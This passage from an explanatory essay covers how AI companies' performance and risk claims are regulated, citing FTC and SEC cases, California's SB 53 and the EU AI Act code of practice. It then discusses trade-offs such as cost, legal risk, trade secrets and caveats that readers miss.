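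In an earlier case, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. In December 2025, however, the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake product reviews. That case was about what customers might do with a tool, whereas the cases against Workado and DoNotPay were about what the companies had claimed about their own products.

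Several AI cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) depended on facts in the checklist. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 over false statements about their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its AI system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for people to take orders, but most orders had needed human help. Presto could have avoided the problem by stating how much human help the system needed.

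California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models or how they manage them. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead the public about whether they follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. It defines catastrophic risk narrowly, roughly as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The law would usually not cover a false claim that a hospital's AI assistant never gets a dose wrong, though the FTC could still act.

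The European Union relies more on documents that regulators see and the public mostly doesn't. Its AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and allowed the European Commission to enforce them with fines from August 2026. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, they keep technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models, and providers of the most capable models also send the Commission's AI Office a report on serious risks. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity, which Workado's 98% figure lacked, means that test results also hold in real use.

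### Costs, secrets and unread caveats

Fuller descriptions cost money, but companies already have most of the eleven facts. Anyone who ran a test knows which version they tested, when, and how many attempts they made. Comparisons and searches for failures are expensive, but a company that can't afford them can make a smaller claim at no extra cost, as in the rewritten version of Alzahrani's finding.

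Legal risk is a more serious drawback of specific claims. Jaworski and Sutton suggest that companies may rationally choose vagueness, because specific statements about risk can expose them to lawsuits or alarm investors. The law adds to this incentive, because a company can be proved wrong if it says its detector is 98% accurate but not if it says the detector is "transforming trust". Regulators can't do much about empty claims, but buyers can treat them as no evidence and ask for a number.

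Trade secrets justify withholding some details. A developer's instructions to its model may be valuable, and publishing test questions lets other developers train on them, which spoils the test. But a denominator or a time window reveals almost nothing about how a system works. Alzahrani kept his conversations private but published his counting rules. Creadore and Woakz released their timing data as counts, without users' identities, so that others could recalculate the results. Under SB 53, developers may remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years.

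A checklist can also become a box-filling exercise, as the Nimrod's safety case did. In Alzahrani's study, for example, every metric satisfied his framework, but the main conclusion still went beyond what they supported. The framework did not cover the sentence that interpreted the numbers. A colleague who had no part in the work could catch this by reading only the table of results, writing down the strongest conclusion it supports, and comparing that with the author's.

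The evidence on whether mandatory disclosure produces empty text is mixed. In Jaworski and Sutton's data, the share of reports that mentioned AI risk grew about fifteenfold from 2020 to 2025, and the share that did so substantively grew by about the same factor. Nearly nine in ten of the reports that mentioned AI risk in 2025 did not concretely describe both the risk and the company's response. But 67 reports were substantive, up from only a handful in 2020.

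A caveat doesn't help readers who miss it. The description under Google's Gemini video disclosed that the responses had been sped up, but many viewers still got the wrong impression. Alzahrani acknowledges the missing baseline in his methods and limitations sections, but a reader who skips to the discussion sees the claim about expanded capacity first. The FTC tells advertisers that a disclosure can qualify a claim but can't correct a false one, and that it should be hard to miss.

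Writers can follow the same rule by putting the limit most likely to change what the reader does in the claim itself, and leaving minor limits for the appendix. For the hospital's assistant, that limit is the comparison with doctors, so "98% accurate" would become "about as accurate as our doctors' own letters, in a test of 200". A manager who reads only that sentence would know to ask how much time the assistant saves.
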